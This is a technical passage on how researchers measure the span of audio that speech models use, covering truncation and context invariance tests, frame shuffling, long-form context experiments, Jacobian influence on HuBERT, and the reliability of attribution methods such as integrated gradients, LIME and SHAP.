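Tang and Glass ran their LSTMs in two ways. In online decoding, the usual method, a single chain of updates runs through the recording, so each label can depend on the whole past. In batch decoding, each label has its own chain, which starts from a zero state and receives only $\kappa$ frames, so ten seconds of speech at 10 milliseconds per frame takes 1,000 chains. Batch decoding forces an LSTM to act as a Markov function without changing its weights.

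Some of the $\kappa$ frames come after the frame that the network is labelling. The LSTMs had a lookahead of 20 frames, which in the paper's definition means that the label for frame $t$ comes from the state at frame $t+19$. A chain of 40 frames therefore covers

$$x_{t-20}, \dots, x_{t+19}$$

or 20 earlier frames (200 milliseconds), the frame itself and 19 later ones. Chains of 35 and 30 frames include only 15 and 10 earlier frames. Tang and Glass conclude that LSTMs use information "40 frames away", but by their own definitions the test removed everything more than 20 frames before the labelled frame.

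The best LSTM for labelling parts of phones had an error rate of 28.59% on the newspaper test set, dev93, when it received its full history. The same network's error rate rose to 36.45% when it received only 40 frames per label, 40.12% with 35 frames, and 46.70% with 30.

The first rise, 7.9 percentage points, cannot be attributed entirely to lost information, because each chain also starts from a zero state in the middle of speech. In training, the network had a zero state only at the beginning of an utterance. The restart can matter even for a cell that holds no information about the past. Suppose the cell's forget gate is always 0.95 and every frame adds 0.05 to the cell's value, whatever the sound. In a long recording the value settles at 1, but after a restart from zero it reaches only 0.87 in 40 frames and 0.79 in 30. Later layers that learned to work with a value of 1 then receive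 a smaller one, and their output may suffer.

Tang and Glass also trained LSTMs on short chains from the start. With 40 frames, the error rate was 31.30%, only 2.7 points higher than with full history. Most of the 7.9 points therefore didn't come from missing information that the task requires. They could still come from missing information that the original network used, since a retrained network may rely on other cues.

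Shortening the chain from 40 to 35 frames gives a result with the same ambiguity. The original network did another 3.7 points worse, but a network trained on 35 frames did slightly better (30.99%) than the one trained on 40. The task evidently did not require the five oldest frames, but the original network either used them anyway or needed them to bring its state into the usual range.

Tang and Glass repeated the experiments with phonemes and whole words as labels. These are the frame error rates on dev93:

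| Label | Trained and run with full history | Same network, cut to 40 frames | Same network, cut to 30 frames | Trained and run on 40 frames | Trained on 40 frames, run with full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of phones | 28.59% | 36.45% | 46.70% | 31.30% | 80.29% |
| Phonemes | 10.76% | 14.99% | 20.59% | 11.50% | 11.24% |
| Words | 31.45% | 44.84% | 53.00% | 31.65% | 56.96% |

They had expected words to require more context than phones. Cutting the history to 40 frames did hurt the word network more, making it 13.4 points worse, but a word network trained on 40 frames was only 0.2 points worse than one trained with full history. From the truncation test alone, they would have greatly overestimated how much distant sound the task requires.

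The lookahead provides separate evidence of memory. The error rate for parts of phones fell from 43.45% with a lookahead of 1 frame, which includes no later sound, to 28.59% with 20. At the longest setting, the network had to process 19 more frames before labelling a given frame. Tang and Glass infer that LSTMs can retain information for at least 20 frames. Since a phone usually lasts several frames, and its neighbours also provide clues, the network may not have needed to retain the labelled frame itself for that long.

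### When extra context does the damage

The last column of the table shows the networks trained on 40-frame chains running online, with the whole past available. The error rate for parts of phones rose from 31.30% to 80.29%. The input still included every frame that the short chain had received, so missing information can't explain the rise. The networks had never updated their state more than 40 times in a row during training, and they failed when the updates continued for a whole utterance.

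Tang and Glass could prevent this failure by making each chain label several consecutive frames during training, so that the network learned to predict from states of different ages. The online error rate was still 80.21% with 5 labels per chain, but it fell to 46.82% with 10 and 33.03% with 15. The phoneme network trained on 40 frames didn't need this change, although the error rate of one trained on 30 frames rose from 12.89% to 21.97% when it ran online. The error added by an unfamiliar state varies too much between networks for an experimenter to subtract a fixed correction.

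A Transformer carries no state from one frame to the next, but unfamiliar context can damage its output too. Swietojanski, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Segmental Attention Decoding With Long Form Acoustic Encodings*, trained a Conformer encoder and an attention decoder on recordings that they had cut into segments. At test time they fed the encoder either the same kind of cut segment or the continuous recording, which gave each vector up to 11.5 seconds of earlier sound and about one second of later sound. The decoder had to transcribe the same segments in both cases. On TED talks, its word error rate was 5.1% with the cut segments and 295% with the continuous recording. (The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors, and the decoder kept transcribing the same stretch over and over.)

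Swietojanski and colleagues point out that cross-attention ignores the order of the encoder's vectors, so the decoder needs another clue to its position in the segment. In training, the vectors near a cut had no context on one side, and the decoder apparently learned to use the resulting difference, which disappears in continuous sound. The error rate was 145% when only explicit position codes were added for the decoder, and 40.3% when only the training was changed to include the surrounding sound. With both changes it was 5.0%, practically the same as for cut segments.

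The extra context lowered the same model's word error rate from 5.8% to 5.4% when a CTC layer proposed transcripts and the attention decoder only ranked them. The context therefore contained useful information, which this method could use even though the other output method failed.

Every test that deletes or blanks part of a recording gives the model unfamiliar input. Silencing *les* creates a gap that rarely occurs in fluent French, and cutting away the sound around a HuBERT frame, as Meng and colleagues did, creates abrupt edges. This usually makes a model look more dependent on the missing sound than it is. An unchanged output is therefore easier to interpret than a changed one, provided the rest of the recording contains no redundant cue.

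### One segment in two contexts

Temporal context invariance tests present each stretch of speech in two different contexts, so nothing has to be deleted. Norman-Haignere, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Multiscale temporal integration organizes hierarchical computation in human auditory cortex*, developed the method for brain recordings. Keshishian, Norman-Haignere and Mesgarani (2021), in *Understanding Adaptive, Multiscale Temporal Integration In Deep Speech Recognition Systems*, applied it to a version of Deep Speech 2 with two convolutional layers and five bidirectional LSTM layers. They had trained the model on LibriSpeech, and its word error rate on the easier test set was 7.6%.

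They chose 6,184 spoken words from LibriSpeech and cut 23 segments around the middle of each word, from 20 milliseconds to 2.48 seconds long. They then joined all the segments of each length in two different random orders, so that each segment occurred twice, with different speech before and after it. A 20-millisecond cross-fade smoothed the joins.

The network processed both sequences, and the researchers recorded the response $r$ of every unit. If segment $s$ starts at time $o_A(s)$ in one sequence and $o_B(s)$ in the other, the cross-context correlation at a lag $t$ after the start is

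$$\rho(t) = \underset{s}{\mathrm{corr}}\big(r_A(o_A(s)+t),\; r_B(o_B(s)+t)\big)$$

Keshishian and colleagues computed the correlation over all 6,184 segments. If a unit responds only to the latest 100 milliseconds of sound and the segments last 200 milliseconds, its response during the second half of each segment can't depend on the neighbouring segments, so the correlation there is 1. If the segments last only 50 milliseconds, the response always depends partly on the neighbouring segments, and the correlation never reaches 1. For each segment length, they took the highest correlation at any lag. They defined a unit's integration window as the shortest segment length at which this peak reaches 0.75, interpolating between the lengths they tested.

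The median window was 58 milliseconds in the first convolutional layer and 592 milliseconds in the last LSTM layer. In an untrained network with random weights, the medians of the five LSTM layers were all between 167 and 204 milliseconds. Training therefore shortened the windows in the layers up to the second LSTM layer and lengthened them from the third LSTM layer onwards. Every LSTM layer had access to the whole input both before and after training, so the architecture doesn't explain the difference.

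The threshold of 0.75 leaves room for a good deal of influence from outside the window. Take a cell whose forget gate always has the value $f$, and suppose, to keep the mathematics simple, that the frames are unrelated to each other. After $n$ frames of a shared segment, the correlation between the two contexts is

$$\rho = 1 - f^{2n}$$

This reaches 0.75 when $f^n = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so the measured window is the cell's half-life, or 135 milliseconds for a gate of 0.95. Half of the cell's total weight is still on sound older than that. A threshold of 0.99 would give the same cell a window of 449 milliseconds. Keshishian and colleagues report that their conclusions didn't depend on the threshold, but the window lengths do.

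With long enough segments, the peak correlation rose above 0.9 for 98.9% of units, so very little of the variation in their responses came from speech further away. But a correlation over thousands of segments is insensitive to rare effects. If a unit responded to a plural article, but only a few segments followed an article, the correlation would hardly fall. Most of the neighbouring segments were also random pieces of other sentences, which seldom provide the grammatical cues of real context.

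The joins between segments might also make an LSTM's windows look shorter than they are in a normal sentence. A sequence of 100-millisecond pieces from random sentences doesn't resemble speech, and the LSTM might clear its cells at each abrupt change. Keshishian and colleagues partly addressed this by leaving the segment in its original surroundings in one of the two contexts and using random neighbours only in the other, and they got similar results. The comparison still needs unnatural speech in one context, because the method requires two different contexts for the same sound.

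The output for a word may also depend on more sound than the 592-millisecond window of a typical unit. The output layer combines hundreds of units, and a few with unusually long windows could matter most. A word also spans many frames, each with its own window. If a word lasted 369 milliseconds, the average for French words in the recordings of Mohebbi and colleagues, and each frame's output depended on a centred window of 592 milliseconds, the outputs for the word would together depend on about 960 milliseconds of sound. *Les* would fall within that range because it comes directly before *livres*, but the method doesn't show whether changing *les* would alter the spelling of *livres*.

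### Windows that stretch with the speech

A word may last twice as long in one recording as in another, so a window can follow either the clock or the speech. Keshishian and colleagues call a window time-yoked if it covers the same number of milliseconds at any speaking rate, and structure-yoked if it expands and contracts with the phones and words. To tell them apart, they slowed down or speeded up the recordings by 20% without changing the pitch, measured the windows again, and computed an adaptation index:

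$$\text{adaptation index} = \frac{I_{\text{mod}}/I_{\text{ref}} - 1}{D_{\text{mod}}/D_{\text{ref}} - 1}$$

Here $I$ is the integration window and $D$ is the duration of the speech, each measured for the modified recording and the original. If speech becomes 20% longer and a window grows from 500 to 580 milliseconds, the index is 0.16/0.20, or 0.8. An index of 0 means the window is fully time-yoked, and 1 means it is fully structure-yoked.

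In the first LSTM layer, the median index was 0.19 for slowed speech and 0.21 for speeded speech. By the third layer, it had risen to 0.84 and 0.63. The untrained network had indices near 0 in every layer. The trained network had learned from the natural variation in its training data to adapt its windows. Slow speech also makes neighbouring frames more alike, but if that alone lengthened the measured windows, they would have lengthened in the untrained network too.

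The later layers may have adapted less to speeded speech because the network recognized it less accurately, with a word error rate of 10.4%, compared with 8.3% for slowed speech. Keshishian and colleagues also point out that people never stretch every sound by the same proportion, so the index might be higher for natural changes in speed.

Tallec and Ollivier derive gates from the need to cope with changes of speed, so their theory predicts that gated networks should be good at this kind of adaptation. Keshishian and colleagues compared Deep Speech 2 with a network of seven bidirectional LSTM layers and with a purely convolutional network, and stopped training each when its word error rate was close to 10%. In all three, later layers had longer windows and adapted more. Adaptation was stronger in the two networks with LSTMs, as the theory predicts, but the comparison covers only one network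 of each kind, and the convolutional one also had a different layout.

Some adaptation clearly doesn't require gates. A convolution's reach is a fixed number of frames, so the convolutional network must have changed how strongly it responded to sound within that reach. Effective context in milliseconds can therefore vary even in a model without memory, and one can't read it from the design or settle it with a single measurement. The researchers selected words spoken at a moderate rate, so the figure of 592 milliseconds for the last LSTM layer applies to speech at that rate.

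In *Time-yoked integration throughout human auditory cortex*, Norman-Haignere, Keshishian and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on Deep Speech 2 with a threefold difference between the slowest and fastest speech, and found the same shift from time-yoked to structure-yoked windows. They then tested 16 epilepsy patients with electrodes in the brain. The median window grew from 75 milliseconds near the primary auditory cortex to 266 milliseconds further away, but it hardly changed with speaking rate, and the cortex scored 0.04 on an index like the one above. *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information within a constrained and context-invariant temporal window* also reports that windows in ferrets follow absolute time. Longer windows in later stages thus don't imply structure-yoked windows, and the network's resemblance to the brain doesn't extend to how their windows respond to slower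 speech.

### Shuffling the frames

An integration window shows how much sound affects a unit, but not whether the order of the sounds matters. In *Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Speaker Recognition Do Not Learn Supra-Segmental Temporal Features*, Neururer, Dellwo and Stadelmann (2023) tested this directly in networks that recognise who is speaking. Earlier papers had credited such networks with learning the rhythm and melody of a person's speech, without checking. Neururer and colleagues shuffled the frames of a spectrogram, which keeps the sound quality of every frame but destroys all patterns over time.

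Neururer and colleagues tested four networks on deciding whether two recordings came from the same person. One was a plain convolutional network, one was recurrent, and two were ResNets, which are deep convolutional networks with residual connections. The researchers trained each network on either intact or shuffled segments of one or two seconds, tested it on both, and averaged the results over five runs. They used TIMIT, which contains clean studio speech, and VoxCeleb, a much larger collection of recordings with background noise. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often. Guessing would give 50%.

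| Network | Data | Trained and tested on intact speech | Trained and tested on shuffled speech | Trained on intact, tested on shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | TIMIT | 6.38% | 5.78% | 11.90% |
| Recurrent | TIMIT | 3.53% | 3.54% | 3.90% |
| ResNet | TIMIT | 4.96% | 5.80% | 9.21% |
| Fast ResNet | TIMIT | 12.20% | 8.95% | 20.47% |
| Convolutional | VoxCeleb | 25.75% | 28.50% | 36.96% |
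| Recurrent | VoxCeleb | 20.67% | 26.58% | 30.00% |
| ResNet | VoxCeleb | 12.49% | 20.36% | 32.19% |
| Fast ResNet | VoxCeleb | 2.39% | 6.60% | 23.45% |

Neururer and colleagues found that, on TIMIT, networks trained only on shuffled frames did about as well as networks trained on intact speech, and two of the four did better. Frame order evidently isn't needed to tell these speakers apart. Storing each speaker's average spectrum also worked better than their convolutional network. They call the networks' behaviour "deep cheating" because the networks use only the easy information in single frames.

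That conclusion fits the recurrent network best. After training on intact speech, its error rate rose only from 3.53% to 3.90% when the test frames were in random order. A network that relied on rhythm or melody could hardly have done so well, especially on unfamiliar input. The convolutional network's error rate nearly doubled. Neururer and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between training and test data. They may be right, but the experiment can't show whether the errors came from the mismatch or from the network's use of frame order.

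The results on VoxCeleb give little support to the paper's title. All four networks did better with intact speech, and the best one had an error rate of 2.39%, against 6.60% when it was trained and tested on shuffled frames. Neururer and colleagues accept that harder recordings lead networks to make some use of patterns over time. These patterns need not be rhythm or melody, because shuffling single frames also destroys the movement from one phone to the next, which takes only a few hundredths of a second. Shuffling blocks of 200 or 300 milliseconds would leave most of these short movements intact, so a rise in errors would be better evidence that the network uses longer patterns.

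They also tried to make rhythm more useful by removing other differences between speakers. In one version of TIMIT, a synthesiser produced every sentence in the same voice but kept each speaker's timing and changes in loudness. The recurrent network had an error rate of 40.39% on intact speech, better than guessing but of little practical value, and 41.53% when frames were shuffled in both training and testing. Timing therefore contained some information about the speaker, but the network could extract very little of it.

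### Replacing distant speech in recent models

Keshishian and colleagues left attention-based models for later work. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance of Audio Models* (2025) found that later layers of Whisper reflected longer stretches of sound than early ones. This evidence is correlational because it is based on how much variation in brain responses each layer shared with spectrogram segments of 50 to 500 milliseconds. Other recent studies of attention-based models have changed the surrounding speech.

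*Prosodic ABX* (2026) compared words in and out of context. The test uses pairs of words that differ only in features such as pitch, and checks whether a model's vectors for two recordings of one word are closer to each other than to its vectors for the other word. In the Japanese recordings, the words came from identical carrier sentences. The study either cut out the word before the model processed it, or ran the model on the whole sentence and kept only the vectors for the word.

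The self-supervised models told the words apart better in context. The paper compares this with human listeners, who judge a word's pitch partly from the speech around it. The carrier sentence always had the same wording, so the wording couldn't reveal which word was coming, but the speaker's pitch in the rest of the sentence might help. A short clip is also unusual input for models trained on longer speech, which could account for part of the difference. Context hardly affected which layers did best. The error curves across layers, with and without context, had a median correlation of 0.93.

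Over much longer distances, cutting recordings into segments causes a problem that Flynn and Ragni (2026), in *Beyond the Utterance*, call context fragmentation. Predictions near the edge of a segment are worse because one side of their context is missing. Suppose a model uses only one second of sound on either side of each frame. About 40% of frames lie within a second of an edge in five-second segments, compared with about 10% in twenty-second segments. Errors would fall as the segments got longer, so the model would appear to use twenty seconds of context.

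Flynn and Ragni measured the effect with Conformers that output text through CTC. On recordings of company earnings meetings, a model with a 20-second window had a word error rate of 27.6% when the windows didn't overlap and 26.2% when they overlapped so that every prediction had sound on both sides. The model could use the same amount of context at one time in both cases.

After correcting for this, they compared models trained with different amounts of context and found that errors on the earnings meetings kept falling as context increased to 21.8 minutes. To find out what the models used from this context, they kept a 20-second target and some of the speech around it, then filled the rest of an hour with either silence or random 20-second pieces from the same recording, other meetings or a radio programme. They scored only the transcript of the target.

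Pieces from the same recording did less harm than pieces from other meetings, which did slightly less harm than pieces from the radio programme. All three fillings contain abrupt joins every 20 seconds, so the joins alone can't explain the differences. Comparing the fillings with each other, rather than with intact speech, deals well with the problem of unfamiliar input, because they are about equally unnatural but carry different information.

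Pieces of the same recording share both a topic and a set of voices with the target. To separate the two effects, Flynn and Ragni had a speech synthesiser read all the transcripts in one standard voice. Synthetic pieces from the same meeting still increased errors the least, which must be due to their words. Flynn and Ragni then made the synthesiser imitate voices from the meetings, and errors fell when the voice resembled the target speaker's, regardless of the words. The models evidently used distant speech to adapt to both the vocabulary and the speaker.

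The order of the distant speech seems to matter as well. With about 0.7 minutes of intact speech around the target and the rest of the hour filled with scrambled speech from the same recording, the error rate was close to that of a model with only 0.7 minutes of context. Useful information in the scrambled speech may have offset the confusion it caused. The two results also came from models trained with different amounts of context, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order.

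Irrelevant speech can also raise the error rate when the talk itself is left uncut. When Flynn and Ragni placed unrelated TED talks before and after the one they were transcribing, errors rose for every method of encoding position. With two of the methods, a model with an hour of such context did worse than one with 10 seconds. A model trained on recordings joined in this way did no better, so unfamiliarity with joined recordings does not seem to explain the errors. Flynn and Ragni suspect that the architecture has trouble ignoring speech unrelated to the current recording.

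## Gradients and attribution scores

Keshishian and colleagues had to rearrange thousands of speech segments to measure the span of sound that affects a unit's response. Derivatives take less work, because the software that trains a neural network can already calculate how fast any number inside the network changes with any number in its input. An experimenter can therefore rate each frame of a recording by its effect on the unit without deleting or replacing any sound. However, a derivative describes only the effect of a very small change in the input.

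### The influence of one frame on another

Meng and colleagues define the influence of an input frame $x_\tau$ on a vector $h_t$ as the overall size of the Jacobian, which is the table of derivatives of every value in $h_t$ with respect to every value in $x_\tau$:

$$s(t,\tau) = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left(\frac{\partial h_{t,d}}{\partial x_{\tau,k}}\right)^2}$$

Here $K$ is the number of values in a frame and $D$ is the number of values in the vector $h_t$. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives of a single value of $h_t$ with respect to the whole recording, so each vector takes $D$ passes. HuBERT's base model has 768 values per vector and 50 vectors per second, so computing the derivatives for one layer over eight seconds of speech takes about 300,000 passes.

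To summarize so many numbers, they add up the influences by time shift, over all frames $t$ and all recordings $n$:

$$S(\sigma) = \sum_{n}\sum_{t} s_n(t, t+\sigma)$$

They then divide by a constant so that the values within a chosen window add up to 1. Without this step, models would be hard to compare, because doubling every value in a vector also doubles its derivatives. With 20-millisecond frames, $S(-10)$ is the share of the influence that comes from 200 milliseconds earlier.

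A slope can be close to zero even though a larger change would matter a great deal. If the output is $\tanh(5x)$ and $x$ is 1, the slope is

$$5\,(1 - \tanh^2 5) \approx 0.0009$$

yet setting $x$ to 0 moves the output from nearly 1 to 0. Trained networks often operate on flat stretches like this. When a recogniser gives a label a probability of 0.999, raising the label's score by a small amount raises the probability by only a thousandth of that amount. Measuring internal vectors instead of probabilities avoids this last flat stretch, but gates and attention weights can saturate in the same way.

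The Jacobian also measures the effect of changing each frame with the others held fixed. An output that averages 50 frames has a slope of only 0.02 with respect to each, though replacing all 50 would change it completely. An output equal to the difference between two neighbouring frames has slopes of 1 and −1, but it hardly changes in real speech because neighbouring frames are similar.

### Effective context in speech Transformers

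Meng and colleagues used both the Jacobian and truncation, which cuts away everything outside a window centred on the frame. They first truncated the input to HuBERT's base model, using newspaper sentences that lasted 7.8 seconds on average. For each layer, they measured how far the vectors moved and how many more errors a linear phone probe made. The phone labels were stable once the window reached 2 seconds, and the vectors once it reached 4. They concluded that HuBERT's effective context is about 2 seconds on either side. That figure comes from the vectors, since the phone labels needed only one second on either side.

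To test whether the task affects how much context a model uses, researchers trained three 6-layer Transformers on the same newspaper speech. One tracked the pitch of the voice, one labelled each frame with its phone, and one labelled each frame with its word. The phone model mislabelled 12.4% of frames and the word model 26.2%. In all three models, frames before and after the current one had roughly equal influence, and this influence dropped quickly with distance. The pitch model used the least context and the word model used the most.

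All three models had the same architecture and used the same recordings, so the differences between them must come from what they had learned to predict. The differences show only what these models use, which may be more than the task requires. Tang and Glass trained a word LSTM on only 0.4 seconds of sound per label, and it did almost as well as one trained with full history.

For HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, Meng and colleagues measured influence from the output of the first convolutional layers, so that the results would describe only the Transformer. In the upper layers of HuBERT, the influence curve was close to that of the supervised phone model and much narrower than that of the word model. This is surprising for models trained to fill in hidden stretches of about 300 milliseconds. It is possibly because they measured influence on intact speech, where a model can find most of what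 it needs in the current frame.

They reduced each curve to a single number, the contextualization score:

$$\text{contextualization} = 1 - S(0)$$

The score is the share of influence that comes from outside the current frame. In the three pretrained models, it rose from the first layer to the seventh and then levelled off below the score of the supervised phone model. In an untrained Transformer, it rose through all the layers, although the influence curves stayed narrow. The score doesn't measure how far away that influence comes from. An output that averages the current frame with one other frame scores 0.5, whether the other frame is the previous one or one from four seconds earlier.

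Linear probes generally predicted phones and words with lower error rates from the vectors of layers with higher contextualization, except in the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0. Phone errors fell steadily from the first layer, but word errors stayed high for several layers and fell only after contextualization reached a certain level. Meng and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum amount of context to predict words well. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because later layers have also undergone more of every other kind of processing. More context also doesn't guarantee better predictions, since their supervised models used more context than the pretrained ones but had slightly higher error rates.

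### Running HuBERT on a live signal

If HuBERT makes little use of distant sound, it should work on live speech, where later audio isn't available yet. Meng and colleagues tested this by sliding a window along the recording and predicting phones from layer 9 with the same linear probe. They didn't retrain the model or the probe.

| Earlier sound | Later sound | Phone error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | Whole recording | 11.9% |
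| Whole recording | 400 ms | 12.5% |
| 2 seconds | 400 ms | 13.7% |

With both limits, the error rate is 1.8 percentage points higher than with the whole recording, or about 15% more errors. (The paper's introduction gives the increase as 1.5 points, which doesn't match these rates.) The increase isn't negligible, but it may be acceptable for a delay of only 400 milliseconds.

The last row is also hard to reconcile with the truncation test. In that test, phone labels stopped changing with one second of sound on either side, but here, shortening the history to two seconds raised the error rate by 1.2 points. HuBERT may depend more on the past when it has little of the future. Past and future would then be partly redundant, and a measurement that keeps both would underestimate how much the model depends on each. Alternatively, the curves in the truncation test may have been too coarse to show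 a difference of one point.

### What agreement between the two methods establishes

Truncation creates abrupt edges that tend to make the effective context look longer than it is, while saturation tends to make the context measured by the Jacobian look shorter. Both methods indicate that HuBERT's context is much shorter than the recordings, so neither problem is likely to have produced that result alone. But the methods agree only roughly. Truncated vectors kept changing until the window included two seconds on either side, whereas most of the influence measured by the Jacobian came from the current frame and those near it.

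Both methods can also miss the same dependence. Suppose an output combines a nearby cue with a distant one:

$$y = \tanh\big(5\,(x_{\text{near}} + x_{\text{far}})\big)$$

If both cues equal 1, the slope for the distant cue is about 0.00000004, and removing that cue by truncation changes the output by less than 0.0001. If noise wipes out the nearby cue, the distant one determines the output. The slope is still only 0.0009, but truncation changes the output from nearly 1 to 0. If this happens in one frame out of a hundred, the average change from truncation is only 0.01. The agreement therefore shows that HuBERT seldom needs distant sound to represent clearly spoken phones, but it doesn't show whether a recogniser built on HuBERT uses distant sound for the few letters that depend on it, such as the silent *s* of *livres*.

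### Attribution scores for sound

Influence averages describe a model's general behaviour, while attribution methods divide a single prediction among the parts of one recording. The simplest method, usually called saliency, takes the derivative of a label's score with respect to each input value, so it can also miss an input's effect where the score is flat.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with this. The method chooses a neutral baseline $x'$, moves from it to the real input $x$ in a straight line, and adds up the slopes on the way:

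$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. For $\tanh(5x)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the score is 0.9999, which is the whole change in the output.

Software approximates the integral using a finite number of steps. If it takes the slope at the end of each step, five steps give a score of 0.50 in this example, 20 give 0.87 and 300 give 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues report using between 20 and 300 steps. Checking completeness can reveal the approximation error, but it can't show that a method credits the right inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that any method designed to satisfy completeness passes this check automatically.

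For sound, the usual baseline is silence. Moving in a straight line from a silent waveform to the recording is equivalent to turning up the volume. Because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, any silent moment gets a score of zero, even though silence can matter, as in the brief closure before the burst of a *t* or the pause between two words.

LIME takes a different approach. It blanks random combinations of segments, records what the model does each time, and fits a linear formula:

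$$g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_d z_d$$

Each $z_j$ is 1 if segment $j$ is intact and 0 if it is blank, and the weight $w_j$ is the segment's score. Versions of the recording that resemble the original count more in the fit.

SHAP estimates the Shapley values described earlier, which average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. Because $n$ inputs have $2^n$ combinations, programs sample a few orders at random. The scores describe the model's prediction, whether or not it was correct, as *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) points out in a study of recognisers that use sound and video.

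Shapley values can detect the redundancy that blanking one frame misses. In the network that outputs the larger of two frames, each frame gets a score of one half when both equal 1. But the scores are the same for a network that outputs the smaller of the two. LIME's linear formula also gives these scores for both networks if it weights all combinations of blanks equally. Scores of one half each for the article and verb in *Les livres sont rouges* could therefore mean that either word is enough to identify the plural, or that both are required.

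Attribution methods can also disagree about the same network. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. When the inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values divide it equally. They call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

Attribution methods also disagree on a real recogniser. *Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition* (Markert, Parracone and colleagues, 2022) applied three methods to Mozilla's DeepSpeech, an LSTM recogniser that chooses a letter for each frame, using 360 recordings. At every step, the network receives the current frame and nine frames on either side, each described by 26 MFCCs. Saliency and a related method, layer-wise relevance propagation, gave the highest scores to frames 9 to 14 of the 19, roughly the middle frame and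 those just after it. SHAP spread its scores evenly over all the frames.

Markert and colleagues suggest that earlier frames score low because the LSTM's memory already contains them, so later frames add more new information. This is plausible, but it also shows a limit of the analysis, which scores only the 19 frames that enter at the current step and not what the LSTM has carried over from earlier steps. An earlier frame could score low and still have determined the letter through the hidden state. The flat SHAP scores are also weak evidence that the model uses its inputs evenly. SHAP had to divide each prediction among 494 values, and the researchers suspect that this large number and their choice of replacement values flattened the scores.

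### Checking scores against known locations

TIMIT has hand-marked phone boundaries, so researchers can check whether an explanation points to the right phone. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, did this for LIME explanations of a phone recogniser built with Kaldi, a standard speech toolkit. They used one sentence that all 630 TIMIT speakers read. For each phone in the output, they blanked random segments of the recording, checked whether the phone still appeared in the transcript, and ranked the segments by LIME's weights.

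Two variants of LIME blank only segments within a sliding window. LIME-WS uses TIMIT's hand-marked segments, which last 78 milliseconds on average, and LIME-TS uses equal segments of 70 milliseconds.

| Method | Right segment ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 40% | 62% | 67% |
| LIME-WS | 49% | 76% | 83% |
| LIME-TS | 86% | 96% | 97% |

Random rankings put the right segment first in at most 3% of cases, and in the top five in 13% to 16%. All three methods clearly locate phones, but LIME-TS's lead is partly due to the scoring. Nearly 40% of the hand-marked segments overlap more than one equal-length segment, usually two, and ranking any of these highly counts as a success.

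For temporal dependence, the more serious problem is how the test defines the right answer. It uses the hand-marked segment, which is where a person heard the phone, so it measures how plausible the scores look to a person. Wu and colleagues blanked out sound only within a window because they thought distant sound was unlikely to affect a phone, so LIME-WS and LIME-TS could not have found a distant influence. Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected to a similar test for images, which measures how much of the score falls inside a box drawn around the object. In their example, the leaf behind a butterfly also received credit, and the network may well have used the leaf.

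One result from Wu and colleagues shows how the validity measure could penalise a correct explanation. The recogniser often mistook the vowel *er* for *uw* at the sixth position in the sentence. Among female speakers, the segments that LIME-WS most often ranked highest for this error came just after it: the closure before a *d*, the *d* and the next vowel. If those sounds caused the error, LIME-WS identified them correctly, but the validity measure would count them as misses. Wu and colleagues accept that, for recognisers that output words, long-range dependencies make it hard to determine which sound should be the right answer.

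A high score in the right place also doesn't mean that the model understood what it heard. In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five audio-language models, which answer written questions about a recording. They assembled 10-second scenes from separate sounds, so they knew exactly when each occurred, and asked questions such as whether one sound came before another. They then blanked short windows to estimate Shapley values, and divided the target sound's share of the total score by its share of the time, so a one-second target with 30% of the score has a ratio of 3.

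Most wrong answers had a ratio above 1. Morais and colleagues conclude that the models often detect where the evidence is but don't reliably interpret it. A ratio above 1 is easy to reach, since 11% of the score is enough for a one-second target. Everyday sounds may also be harder than speech for these models. Still, the experiment separates whether a sound affects the answer from whether the model interprets it correctly, which a heat map combines, because blanking a sound can change the answer even if the model misinterprets it.

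### Agreement between training runs

Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, tested whether an attribution method gives the same result when repeated under similar conditions. They fine-tuned the base wav2vec 2.0 model nine times for each task, starting from the same pretrained weights but with different random seeds. The tasks were to identify a speaker's gender, to tell 40 speakers apart, and to identify the action, object and location in a spoken command. Accuracy was at least 99% on every task.

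For each test recording, the overlap between two models is the share of the highest-scoring 20% of the input in one model that is also in the top 20% for the other. The nine models form 36 pairs, and random scores would overlap by about 20%. The overlap was measured separately for scores on the raw waveform, on a spectrogram, and on the vectors from the model's convolutional layers.

Agreement was below 60% for nearly all combinations of method, task and input. The one clear exception was integrated gradients on the convolutional vectors in the gender task, where median agreement was about 70%, with a wide spread. Integrated gradients usually had the highest agreement, but it was still below 50% on most tasks. LIME was often barely better than chance when it blanked spans as short as 10 milliseconds. Agreement depended more on the method than on the type of input.

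Averaging the scores over each word didn't help, but blanking whole words made agreement much higher on the command tasks. Shen and colleagues explain that the commands depend on specific words, so removing one of those words has a clear effect in every model. Removing 10 milliseconds from the middle of a word has little effect on any of them because the neighbouring sound contains nearly the same information, so the ranking depends on tiny differences. Agreement was lower for the location than for the action or object, perhaps because other words in the command also indicated the location. No combination was consistently reliable for gender or speaker identity.

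Low agreement can mean that the method is bad or that the models really differ. Shen and colleagues assume that models with the same starting point and nearly perfect accuracy rely on similar features. As evidence, they report that the models' answers had a Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.98 on every task, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. But on recordings that at least one model got wrong, kappa was only 0.36 for gender, 0.68 for speakers and 0.52 to 0.60 for the commands.

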